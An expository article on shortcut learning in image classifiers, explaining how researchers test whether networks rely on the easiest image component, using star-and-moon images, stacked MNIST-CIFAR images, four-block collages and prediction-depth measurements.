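# Easy examples and shortcut learning: do neural networks classify from the easiest part of an image?

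## Shortcut learning and the two meanings of "easy"

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning system gives right answers for a reason that stops holding once conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought many such failures together under this name. In one, a neural network labeled cows correctly on grassland but failed when the cow stood on a beach. In another, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for example by a metal token on the scan, and got reasonable results by combining that with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

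In both cases the image contained several clues to its label, and the network used one its designers had not intended. A popular explanation is that this clue was the easiest to learn. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, write that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem". Whether that is true of image classifiers depends a good deal on what "easiest" means and whether it describes part of an image or a whole image.

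### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an image's pixel values and outputs one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one, giving class $k$ the probability $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

Training needs images whose correct class, the label, someone already knows. For each image a loss function measures how bad the network's output was. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. An output of 0.99 for the right class costs about 0.01, and an even guess between two classes costs about 0.69. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter at once, which small change would lower the loss, and takes a step in that direction:

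$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of images, and this method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

This procedure changes the parameters only in response to the gap between output and label. It doesn't specify that the network must recognize cows or lungs, so the network can learn to use any property of the pixels that helps close the gap.

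To check the result, researchers hold back some labelled images and measure accuracy on those. They normally split the collection at random, so that the training and test images come from the same distribution (i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed). This test catches overfitting, where a network has in effect memorised its training images and fails on new ones, but it cannot catch a network that detects grass instead of cows, because the cows in the test set stand on grass too. Two rules that give the same answers on practically every image from a distribution will get practically the same score on any test set drawn from it, however large. To tell the rules apart, researchers need images on which the two give different answers. These have to come from a different distribution, and are called out-of-distribution images.

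This research often uses two public collections of labelled images. *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) provides 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of single digits, all scaled to a standard size and centred. The images are grey-level, 28 by 28 pixels, with an empty background. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including automobile, truck, bird and frog, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The objects vary in pose, colour and surroundings, which makes them much harder to classify than the digits.

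### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a small experiment in which the ordinary test does not reveal the problem at all. The task was to tell stars from moons. They generated 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half containing a single star and half a single moon. Stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and moons only in the top left or bottom right.

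They trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units on these images. In such a network, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. After five epochs it classified the training images with 100% accuracy, and it also did well on new images with the same placement. They then tested it on 2,000 images in which either shape could appear anywhere on the canvas. Accuracy fell to 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, because the network had learned to classify by position.

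At least three rules classify the training images correctly: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Although people expect the rule to be shape, *Shortcuts*, an account for general readers in The Gradient by members of the same team, points out that nothing in the training images favours shape over position.

Something must have tipped the balance all the same, and a second network gives a hint of what. It trained on the same 4,000 images and scored 100% both on them and on the images with random placement. This network was convolutional: it slides the same small filters over the whole image, and at the end it averaged their responses over all positions, which throws away most of the information about where a shape is. For the fully connected network, a position rule is about as simple as a rule can get. One weighted sum of the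 pixels is enough, with positive weights in the stars' two quarters and negative weights in the moons'. The convolutional network can hardly express that rule at all. So ease depends on the network as well as on the image. (The convolutional network's perfect score does not prove that it used shape, though. A network that counted white pixels would also pass, because the test moved the shapes without resizing them.)

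The *intended feature* is the property that the designers want the network to classify by, which is shape in this experiment. Many papers call it the core feature. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change, because it does not use the intended feature. A *spurious feature*, here position, is associated with the label in the training data but need not be elsewhere. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) defines this association in terms of probabilities. In the training data, the spurious feature $s$ follows a distribution $P(s \mid y)$ that depends on the label $y$, but in the test data it follows a distribution $P(s)$ that does not.

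Some stricter definitions exclude the star-and-moon example. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper about software that picks an algorithm to suit a problem, counts a feature as spurious only if it carries information about the target during training that the core feature lacks. That makes sense for messy data in which no single feature is a perfect predictor. In the star-and-moon images, shape fully determines the label, so position adds no information and would not count as spurious, even though the network relied on it.

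*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) finds no unified formal definition of a shortcut and lists three approaches in use. Some researchers define a shortcut by its failure on new kinds of data, some by the lack of a causal link between feature and label, and some by its fragility under tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input. Failure on new kinds of data is the easiest to test, because researchers can change the conditions and count the errors.

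Murali and colleagues argue that a spurious feature does harm only when it is easier for the particular network to learn than the core feature. Their example is a network that must sort images of numbers into even and odd. Suppose every odd number in the training set comes with a white patch. The patch is easier to detect than oddness, so the network uses it and does badly once the patch no longer goes with the label. If each even number instead has a composite number in the corner and each odd number has a prime, the network does not use the extra clue, because telling primes from composites is harder than the original task.

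### Easy components and easy examples

In that argument "easy" describes a feature. Elsewhere in the same literature it describes a whole image, and this leads to a different claim.

The claim about features says that *within an image*, a network classifies from the easiest component. A component is one separable part of the input that carries information about the label, and the easy component is the one that the network learns to classify from with the least training or the simplest function. (Researchers have several ways to measure this, which do not have to agree.)

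The claim about images is that a network learns its shortcuts from the easy examples in a dataset. An easy example is a whole training image that networks classify correctly early in training or with few layers.

It is easy to move from the claim about components to the claim about examples. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, start from the premise that "all shortcuts are simple". They reason that a very small network, which can learn only simple rules, should do well on exactly those images that contain a shortcut. So they train such a network first and then give each image the weight $1 - p$ when training a larger one, where $p$ is the small network's probability for the correct label, so that images the small network has mastered count for little. The step from features to images works if the images contain a simple shortcut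 and the small network cannot learn the intended feature. It works less well if the intended feature is itself simple in some images, and Dagaev and colleagues did expect to suppress some images without shortcuts. They also say that they care about whether simple means suffice for an image, which they distinguish from its difficulty as such, though this distinction tends to get lost.

The way ease is measured further blurs the distinction between easy examples and easy features. Murali and colleagues study how easy a feature is, but their main measure, prediction depth, scores individual images by how many layers the network needs before its classification settles. They average those scores over a dataset to get a score for the feature. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) connects the two meanings in one sentence, which says that training prioritizes simple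 data points and therefore simple functions.

Evidence for the claim about components does not necessarily support the claim about examples. In the stars and moons experiment, position predicted the label in every training image, so the result shows which clue the network learned but not whether some images did more than others to teach it. An image can also be easy because the intended feature is so clear, as in a side-on photograph of a horse against a plain wall. Such a picture probably would not teach a network to rely on grass.

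Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, showed that a network can learn to rely on an easy feature from hard images but not from easy ones. They drew a line, which is an easy feature, through the centre of 100 training images from one CIFAR-10 class, or 2% of that class. To test whether the network relied on the line, they added it to test images of another class and counted how many the network then assigned to the first. The network relied on the line heavily when the 100 training images were the hardest in the class, judged before the line was added, and little or not at all when they were the easiest. This is probably because the line can reduce the loss only slightly on an image the network already classifies correctly from the object, but can reduce it much more on an image the network keeps misclassifying.

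### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones, has been proposed as a common explanation for both claims. If a rule that uses only the easy component is simpler than one that uses the rest, simplicity bias would favour the easy component. If training finds simple functions first, the images that the network learns early will be those that a simple function classifies correctly. In both cases, the simple function could use either the intended feature or a spurious one.

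Researchers at first welcomed simplicity bias because it might explain why large networks work on new images. A large network has enough parameters to fit its training images perfectly and still fail on every new one, yet SGD usually finds a good solution. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) compared networks during training with linear classifiers, which only compute one weighted sum of the pixels. On a task that split the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, a linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's early success (measured as information about the label), against 31% for an equally informative random classifier. The network also kept what it had learned in this phase as it fit the remaining images. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) summarizes the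 idea that networks add only as much complexity as the data require, which would protect them from overfitting.

A preference for simple functions gives this protection only when simple functions describe the data, and *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) warns that it will probably hurt on more random data. There is also some dispute over whether training causes the bias. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that found the bias in networks with random weights, before any training.

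*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) argues that the preference for simple rules, which earlier work had praised, can also be harmful. Its example is a classifier for white swans and bears. Colour alone gets nearly everything right except polar bears, while shape would get those right too but takes a more complex function. The paper argues that training can stop at the simple rule and ignore the complex one altogether, and that this could help to explain why networks are so brittle when conditions change. Earlier work described networks learning simple rules before complex ones, which does no harm if a network that starts with colour later learns shape, but a network that uses colour instead of ever learning shape has a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) argues that the bias favours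 simple shortcuts when training data are scarce, but can also keep a network away from complicated spurious clues that it would pick up with more data.

To find out which of these happens, we need to know what features an image contains, and nobody has a general and rigorous way to identify them in ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, give this as the reason the field turned to partly artificial images. Shah and colleagues, for example, place an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, pairing a zero with an automobile or a one with a truck. Either half is enough to determine the label, so an experimenter can replace one half at random and see whether the network's answer changes.

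## How a stacked-image test works and what it found

The test that Shah and colleagues built from digits and photographs is known as MNIST-CIFAR, after its two sources. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025), a paper about networks that learn without labels, calls it the standard test for simplicity bias.

### Building the stacks

Each stack is 64 pixels high and 32 wide, with a digit in the top half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the bottom half. The digits are slightly smaller than the photographs and have no colour, so Shah and colleagues added a black border to each digit and copied its grey values into the red, green and blue channels. Stacks of a zero and an automobile form one class, and stacks of a one and a truck form the other. There are 50,000 stacks for training and 10,000 for testing.

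They trained their networks with SGD for up to 500 epochs, stopping early if the training loss fell below 0.01. They did not use data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training images.

A network trained this way classifies new stacks almost perfectly, whichever half it uses.

### Redrawing one half

To randomise the digit, the experimenter replaces the digit in a test stack with one drawn at random from both classes, leaving the photograph and label unchanged. A network that classifies by the digit alone will now be right about half the time, because that is how often the new digit matches the label. A network that uses only the photograph will score as well as before.

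Shah and colleagues define this for any part of an input. Let $S$ be the set of pixels to randomise and $S^c$ the rest. Draw a labelled stack $(x^S, x^{S^c}, y)$, then separately draw a replacement $\bar{x}^S$ from the same collection without looking at the label. The *S-randomised accuracy* of a classifier $f$ is how often it still gives the original label:

$$\text{Acc}_S(f) = \Pr\left[f(\bar{x}^S, x^{S^c}) = y\right]$$

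They run the test in both directions, once with the digit as $S$ and once with the photograph. With two equally common classes, both directions produce the same mix of images, because the digit and the photograph are unrelated and half of the stacks are mismatched, such as a zero above a truck. The directions differ only in which answer counts as correct, which is the photograph's class when the digit is randomised and the digit's class when the photograph is randomised. On a mismatched stack, the network's answer must match either the digit or the photograph, so the two randomised accuracies add up to roughly the ordinary accuracy plus 0.5, and measuring the second adds very little information.

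### Why accuracy is not enough

A randomised accuracy of 0.5 looks like proof that the network ignores the remaining half, but it isn't. With two classes, the network's output comes down to a single number, the difference between its two logits, which can serve as one logit: above zero it means the truck class, below zero the automobile class. Suppose this logit is

$$3s + c$$

where $s$ is +1 for a one and −1 for a zero, and $c$ is +1 for a truck and −1 for an automobile. On ordinary stacks the logit is 4 or −4, and the network is always right.

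When the digit is randomised, truck stacks get a logit of 4 or −2 and automobile stacks get 2 or −4, each half of the time. The digit always determines the sign, so accuracy is 0.5, the same as for a network with the logit $3s$, which ignores the photograph. But if we compare a random truck stack with a random automobile stack, there are four equally likely pairs of logits. The truck stack has the higher logit in three of them (4 and 2, 4 and −4, −2 and −4) and the lower one only when the pair is −2 and 2. It therefore scores higher 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a network that ignores the photograph (counting ties as half). The higher figure shows that this network uses the photograph, which can't be seen from accuracy alone.

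Randomising the photograph instead would not have revealed it either. Stacks with a one would score 4 or 2 and stacks with a zero −2 or −4, so every answer would still be right and every positive would still outscore every negative. The informative measurement for the photograph is how well the scores still rank positives above negatives when the *digit* is random.

This is why Shah and colleagues also report a randomised AUC, short for area under the curve. In much of machine learning, AUC means the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Their formal definition instead uses the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of images above some cut-off that are positive) against recall (the share of all positives that lie above it) as the cut-off moves. With classes of equal size, both versions equal 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a score unrelated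 to the label. The network above would get 0.75 on the first version and, with the area computed in steps, about 0.83 on the second.

AUC depends only on the order of the logits, so the test also compares the logits themselves. If a network ignores the photograph, redrawing the photograph should leave the distribution of logits in each class unchanged. The $3s + c$ network would fail this check, because its truck-class logits would change from all 4s to a mixture of 4s and 2s. If a network relies only on the digit, redrawing the digit should make the logits look shuffled between the two classes.

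A network might also ignore the harder half of a stacked image because it cannot learn to tell automobiles from trucks. To rule this out, the experimenter trains the same kind of network on the harder half alone. If that network scores well, the photographs are usable, so a network that ignores them in the stacks does so for some other reason.

### Results on digits and photographs

Shah and colleagues tested four convolutional networks designed for photographs: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. The AUC of all four stayed at 1.00 when the photograph was randomised, but fell to about 0.5 when the digit was randomised.

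Two further versions of the stacks tested whether this result depended on the particular classes. One replaced the digits zero and one with one and four, and the other replaced the photographs of automobiles and trucks with photographs of airplanes and ships. The table gives the AUC with the digit randomised.

| Network | 0 + automobile vs 1 + truck | 1 + automobile vs 4 + truck | 0 + airplane vs 1 + ship |
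|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

With the photograph randomised, the figure is 1.00 in all twelve cases. The logits show the same pattern. Randomising the photographs left the distribution of the positive stacks' logits essentially unchanged, while randomising the digits spread those logits over both classes.

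The control came out clearly too: GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the task of telling the automobiles from the trucks with no digit present. So at least this network could learn the photographs well, and in the stacks it didn't use them. (The two halves are not quite equally good clues in practice, since networks classify the digits almost without error.)

Shah and colleagues conclude that the networks rely exclusively on the digit and are invariant to the photograph. Several entries in the table are slightly above 0.50, though, so it is worth asking how much use of the photograph they would allow. In the $3s + c$ example even a tiny weight on $c$ would give 75%, because all zeros had exactly the same effect on the logit. Real zeros differ from one another, and that variation drowns out small contributions from the photograph. As a rough model, suppose that among stacks with the same digit class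 the logits follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, that the photograph shifts the logit up or down by $\delta$, and that the two digit classes lie far apart. Then a random positive outscores a random negative with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\delta/\sigma\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The highest value in the table, 0.54, would correspond to a shift of about one seventh of $\sigma$. This calculation uses the ranking version of AUC, so it is only a guide to the size of the effect, but it suggests that any influence of the photograph was very small. "Almost entirely ignored" seems a safer description than "completely ignored".

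These four networks are all convolutional and date from 2020 or earlier, but the finding has held up on newer designs. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a small vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine information across them. It classified 99.85% of ordinary stacks correctly, 99.85% with the photograph randomised, and 48.05% with the digit randomised. (Chance is 50%, but random draws can give a score slightly below that.) They also trained a version with a penalty that pushes the network towards smoother, simpler functions, and its scores were almost identical, at 99.90%, 99.90% and 47.95%. Zhang and colleagues present this as a failure of their method, which improved performance on other tasks but did not make the network use the photograph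 here. They report only accuracy, which is enough to show that the digit decides the answer, but not enough to show whether the photograph has some weaker effect on the logit.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, used a harsher variant. Instead of redrawing the digit at random, Yunis always swapped it for one of the opposite class, so that every test stack was mismatched instead of half of them. A fully connected network with four layers, after ordinary training, got nearly 100% of these stacks wrong. Swapping the photographs made no difference to its error. Yunis also tried Muon, a recent alternative to the usual update rules, which its designers intended to make better use of weaker patterns in the data. It did not get the network to use the photograph either. (Yunis's main interest is a training method that does, which belongs to a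 later section.)

The error of nearly 100% under swapping and the accuracy of 50% under random redrawing reflect the same behaviour. A network that follows the digit gets every matched stack right and every mismatched one wrong. Random redrawing produces both kinds, while swapping leaves only mismatched stacks. The $3s + c$ network would also get every swapped stack wrong. Like accuracy, a swap test therefore shows which half determines the answer when the two conflict, but it can miss the other half's contribution.

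The test also works with more than two classes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used all ten digits and all ten CIFAR-10 classes. During training, each digit always appeared above photographs from one particular class. The test stacks broke this pairing, and the results again indicated that the network relied mainly on the digit.

### Collages with four parts

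In a stack with two halves, the digit is the only competitor that the photograph has. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, extended the test to four. Each of their images, called collages, is a square of four blocks:

- a handwritten zero or one from MNIST
- a zero or one from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers
- a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing
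- an automobile or truck from CIFAR-10

All of the blocks are in greyscale, and during training all four indicate the label perfectly. There are 51,200 training collages.

Teney and colleagues built four test sets of 10,240 collages and, in each set, randomised all blocks but one. A score above 50% on the SVHN test set, for example, can come only from the house number, because nothing else in the collage carries information about the label. They did not randomise just one block at a time because a network might use two blocks when either one is sufficient. Randomising one of them might then have little effect, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network did not use it.

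They then trained a small fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 16 units, on shrunken versions of the collages. As a control, they also trained it on four training sets, each with only one informative block. These runs give an upper bound on how well the network can do with each block, and show which blocks are harder for it. For the main result, they trained 32 copies from different random starting points and reported the best copy's score on each test set, averaged over five repetitions.

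| Accuracy when only this block is informative at test time | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this block informative in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| All four blocks informative in training, best of 32 | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |

Even the best of the 32 networks scored at or barely above chance on everything except the handwritten digit. The result is most striking for the house number, which the same network classifies with 89.7% accuracy when there is nothing easier to use.

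For comparison, consider a network that classified each of the four blocks as accurately as the upper bounds allow, took a majority vote and guessed when the vote was tied. If it made no errors on individual blocks, it would score 69%, because of the eight equally likely outcomes for the three random blocks, four leave a majority for the right answer, three produce a tie and one produces a wrong majority. Allowing for errors, the expected scores are about 65% for SVHN, 60% for Fashion-MNIST and 57% for CIFAR-10. The networks actually scored 50.0%, 51.2% and 50.1%, so they did not come close to using the four blocks equally. As with the vision transformer, these scores only measure accuracy, so a small contribution from the other blocks could have gone unnoticed.

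The collages make some simple explanations less likely. The photographs are in greyscale, so a difference between colour and grey images cannot explain why the digit wins. The losing blocks also include digits, so a general preference for digits doesn't explain the result either. However, the network was tiny and the images were coarse, which is why the upper bound for CIFAR-10 is only 68.7%. A photograph that yields 68.7% provides much weaker competition for the digit than one that yields 95.4%. The two experiments are most convincing together, because the large networks could classify the photographs well and the small network was given three other clues of varying difficulty.

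### Mismatched stacks and extrapolation

A network never sees a zero stacked above a truck during training, but some of the images in a randomisation test are such stacks. The network's behaviour on them might be a poor guide to how it works on normal stacks.

Statisticians have debated this problem for years in connection with permutation importance, a close relative of the randomisation test. Permutation importance measures how much a model depends on one input by shuffling that input's values among the examples and recording how much the loss rises. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that the result can be highly misleading when inputs depend on one another. In their example, a model includes both sex and pregnancy, so shuffling the pregnancy column makes it predict outcomes for pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*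 (2026) raises the same objection, with examples such as retired children.

Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the effect on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. Ten inputs determined the output through a weighted sum, and five of them had the same weight. When all inputs were generated independently, random forests (a method that averages many decision trees), neural networks and linear models all gave the correct ranking of the inputs. When two of the five equally weighted inputs were given a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still gave the correct ranking, but the random forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three, and often above an input with a larger weight. Shuffling one of the correlated inputs had created combinations that hardly occurred in training, so the random forests and neural networks had almost no data on which to base their predictions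 for them.

The problem is more extreme in MNIST-CIFAR, because the two halves always match in training, so training includes no mismatched stacks. But the test has to use them, because they are the only images on which a network that classifies by the digit and one that classifies by the photograph give different answers.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, describe this as a choice between two flaws. One can redraw an input without regard to the others, which forces the model to extrapolate. Or one can redraw it from the values that normally occur alongside the others, which avoids extrapolation but makes correlated inputs seem less important than they are. In the stacks, the second option would mean replacing a zero with another zero whenever there is an automobile underneath. A network that relied on nothing but the digit would give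 the same answers as before, and the test would find that the digit did not matter. (Zhu and Apley propose a third way, which adds up the effects of small changes within the range of the data. It is hard to see how that would help here, since there is no gradual path of normal stacks from a zero with an automobile to a one with a truck.)

Hooker and Mentch also discuss randomising the input in the training data and training a new model. This avoids testing on strange combinations, but it doesn't reveal what the original network used when it had both the digit and the photograph. A network trained with random digits has to learn the photographs, and if it does well, the digit was not necessary for the task. The control on photographs alone establishes essentially the same thing.

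Redrawing the digit is also better than blacking it out. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) point out in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a black square is not neutral. A one usually has fewer white pixels than a zero, so a network may treat the empty half as more like a one. A redrawn digit looks like the digits in training, and only its combination with the photograph is new.

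The extrapolation objection probably doesn't weaken the main finding much. If mismatched stacks disrupted the networks, their answers should become erratic and their logits should change. But when Shah and colleagues redrew the photographs, half of the resulting stacks were mismatched, and the networks still separated the digit classes perfectly, with essentially the same logits. The swap test supports the same conclusion. A network answering erratically would be wrong about half the time on two classes, but Yunis's network was wrong nearly every time. The bias that Hooker and Mentch found is also in the opposite direction, since extrapolation made correlated inputs look too important, while the photograph appeared to have almost no importance.

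The objection does limit what "uses the digit" can mean. The tests show that the digit decides the answer when the two halves conflict. They can't show that a network would behave the same way under every other change, such as blurring or removing the digit. The study of shortcuts, though, is concerned with behaviour outside the training distribution.

### Randomising during training

Papers that use these stacks randomise at two stages, and the results are easy to confuse. In the tests described so far, the two halves agreed in every training image, and the experimenter randomised the pairing only after training. In other experiments, the digit is already wrong in some training images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on stacks in which the digit matched the label 100%, 99% or 95% of the time, while the lower half always matched. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a comparison of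 two training algorithms, also used a 95% match.

A randomly chosen digit still has the right class half of the time, so randomising the digit in 10% of the training stacks leaves 95% of them matched.

A few mismatched stacks change what the network has to learn. If the digit is always right, a network can bring its training loss as close to zero as it likes from the digit alone. If the digit is right in 95% of stacks, the best that a rule based only on the digit can do is to give the digit's class a probability of 0.95, and its average loss is then

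$$-0.95 \ln 0.95 - 0.05 \ln 0.05 \approx 0.20$$

With a 99% match the figure is about 0.06. To get below it, the network must either learn something from the photographs or memorise the exceptions. Randomising at test time measures which clue a network uses when both predict the label equally well in training. Randomising in training makes the photograph the more reliable clue, and measures whether that advantage is enough to make the network use it.

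Experiments with partly mismatched training data usually also use a different score. They sort the test stacks into four groups, one for each combination of digit and lower half, and report the accuracy on the worst group. A network that follows only the digit gets 0% on this measure because it is wrong on every mismatched stack, even though its randomised accuracy would be 50%. Kirichenko and colleagues found exactly 0% for a convolutional network trained with a 100% match, in agreement with Shah and colleagues. When they lowered the match to 99% or 95%, the network learned the harder half well.

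## What makes one image component easier than another

In the stacks and collages, the networks used the handwritten digit, and the usual explanation is that the digit was the easiest component. But if "easiest" just means "the one the network ends up using", this explanation is true by definition and no experiment could contradict it.

To avoid this circularity, researchers need to measure how easy each component is before they train a network on the components together. They can then rank the components, train the network, and check whether it uses the easiest one. A measure taken from the jointly trained network cannot test this, because it may only reflect which component the network came to use.

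### Counting straight pieces

Shah and colleagues measure how complex a feature is by the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. To control this number exactly, they generate points instead of images, and each coordinate of a point predicts the label in its own way.

On a linear coordinate, negative examples lie between −1 and −0.1 and positive examples between 0.1 and 1, so one cut at zero separates them. On a slab coordinate, the two classes alternate in bands, so separating them takes four cuts for five bands and six cuts for seven.

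In a plot with the linear coordinate on the horizontal axis and a 5-slab coordinate on the vertical axis, the negatives form three blobs on the left, at the bottom, middle and top. The positives form two blobs on the right, level with the gaps between the negative ones. A single vertical line separates the classes. Four horizontal lines would also separate them, as would a zigzag that winds between the blobs and stays further from all of them. A large network could learn the zigzag, which uses both coordinates and is more robust to small changes in the input, but the trained networks learned the vertical line.

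In the main experiments, each point had 50 coordinates, one of them linear and the rest 5-slabs. Shah and colleagues rotated the data at random so that no single input number corresponded to a single coordinate. In fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, redrawing the linear coordinate lowered the AUC to 0.5, while redrawing all the slabs at once left it at 1.0. Networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples when the linear coordinate was removed.

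Even with 249 slab coordinates and only one linear coordinate, a network with 2,000 hidden units relied only on the linear one. When Shah and colleagues combined one 5-slab coordinate with many 7-slab coordinates, the networks used the 5-slab one, so the preferred coordinate did not have to be linear, only simpler than the others.

They then made the simple feature less accurate than the others. For 10% of the examples, the linear coordinate now fell between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever the class. A cut at zero mislabels half of those, so the linear coordinate used alone gives the right label 95% of the time, a measure called its predictivity. The other coordinates were 7-slabs with a predictivity of 100%. Six fully connected networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, and just under 50% when the linear coordinate was redrawn. Networks of the same sizes reached 100% when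 trained on the slabs alone. A search over learning rate, batch size and two other settings did not change the result.

The same networks classified 98.4% to 99.9% of their *training* examples correctly, more than they could using the linear coordinate alone. They presumably memorised many of the ambiguous examples, although learning just one slab would have been enough to classify all of them.

This extreme result does not hold for every pair of components. In the stacked images of Kirichenko and colleagues, where the digit matched the label 95% of the time, the network did learn the harder half. The number of straight pieces ranks features by complexity, but it doesn't show how much more predictive a complex feature must be before a network will learn it.

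This measure is also hard to apply to real images, because nobody knows how many straight pieces it takes to separate, for example, automobiles from trucks. Shah and colleagues treat the digit as the counterpart of the linear coordinate and the photograph as the counterpart of a slab. The analogy is plausible, but it isn't based on a count of the pieces.

### Training on one component at a time

How easy an image component is can be measured by the accuracy a network reaches when only that component carries information. Teney and colleagues measured this in control runs on the four-block collages. Accuracy was highest for the MNIST digit, which was also the block the networks used when all four were informative.

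But accuracy alone can't be the right measure in general, because it mixes up how hard a component is to learn with how predictive it is once learned. On the ordinary slab data, a network can get 100% from either kind of coordinate, yet networks clearly favour the linear one. On the noisy slab data, the slabs score 100% and the linear coordinate 95%, so ranking by accuracy would wrongly make the slabs the easier component.

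Learning speed separates these better. A researcher can count how many training steps or examples a network needs before it does well on a component, whatever its final accuracy. (Another option is to ask how well a component's class can be decoded from a network before any training.)

### Prediction depth

Murali and colleagues count layers instead. To compute prediction depth, a measure that Baldock and colleagues introduced in 2021, they pass a sample of training images through a trained network and record the activity at every layer. Then they pass the image of interest through the same network. At each layer they find the 29 training images with the most similar activity and take a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the vote no longer changes:

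$$\text{PD}(x) = \min\{k : f_k(x) = f_i(x) \text{ for all } i > k\}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the result of the vote at layer $k$. The depth counts as undefined if the vote is close to even in any of the last three layers. Varying the number of neighbours from 5 to 30 made little difference.

MNIST digits averaged 2.2, Fashion-MNIST clothing 3.9, Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) 5.0, SVHN house numbers 5.9 and CIFAR-10 photographs 6.8. The figure was 1.1 for Kuzushiji characters with a white patch in the corner that indicated the class.

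Murali and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on stacked images with two classes. They paired each kind of bottom half with a deeper top half in one dataset and a shallower one in another. After training, they blacked out the top half and measured how well the network still classified the images. The table gives averages over four runs, with prediction depths in brackets.

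| Top half | Bottom half | Accuracy with the top half blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 98.95% ± 0.30 |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 50.75% ± 2.96 |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 98.30% ± 1.08 |
| MNIST (2.2) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 50.48% ± 2.64 |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.50% ± 0.66 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST with patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.78% ± 20.03 |

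In the first five rows, depth predicts the outcome almost perfectly. This is decent evidence against the circularity objection, since the depths are those of the separate datasets, not the stacks.

The last row is less clear. The patch is only 1.1 layers shallower than the digit, and the accuracy varied widely between runs. Murali and colleagues explain that when two components have similar depths, which one the network uses depends on its random starting weights. This is hard to confirm with four runs, but it fits the large spread. The digit and the clothing differ by only 1.7 layers, but the network consistently used the digit in that pairing.

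To explain why depth might be related to which component a network uses, Murali and colleagues connect depth to *usable information*, which is only the information that a given family of networks can extract. For example, encrypting a set of images destroys no information about their labels, but it makes the labels much harder for a network to predict. Murali and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about how networks process images, that a spurious feature that lowers the prediction depths in a dataset by a large enough margin also raises the usable information. Because the proof requires that margin, it does not settle cases such as the patch and the digit. Usable information also depends on the kind of network, which fits the star-and-moon experiment, where position was an easy clue for one network but not for the other.

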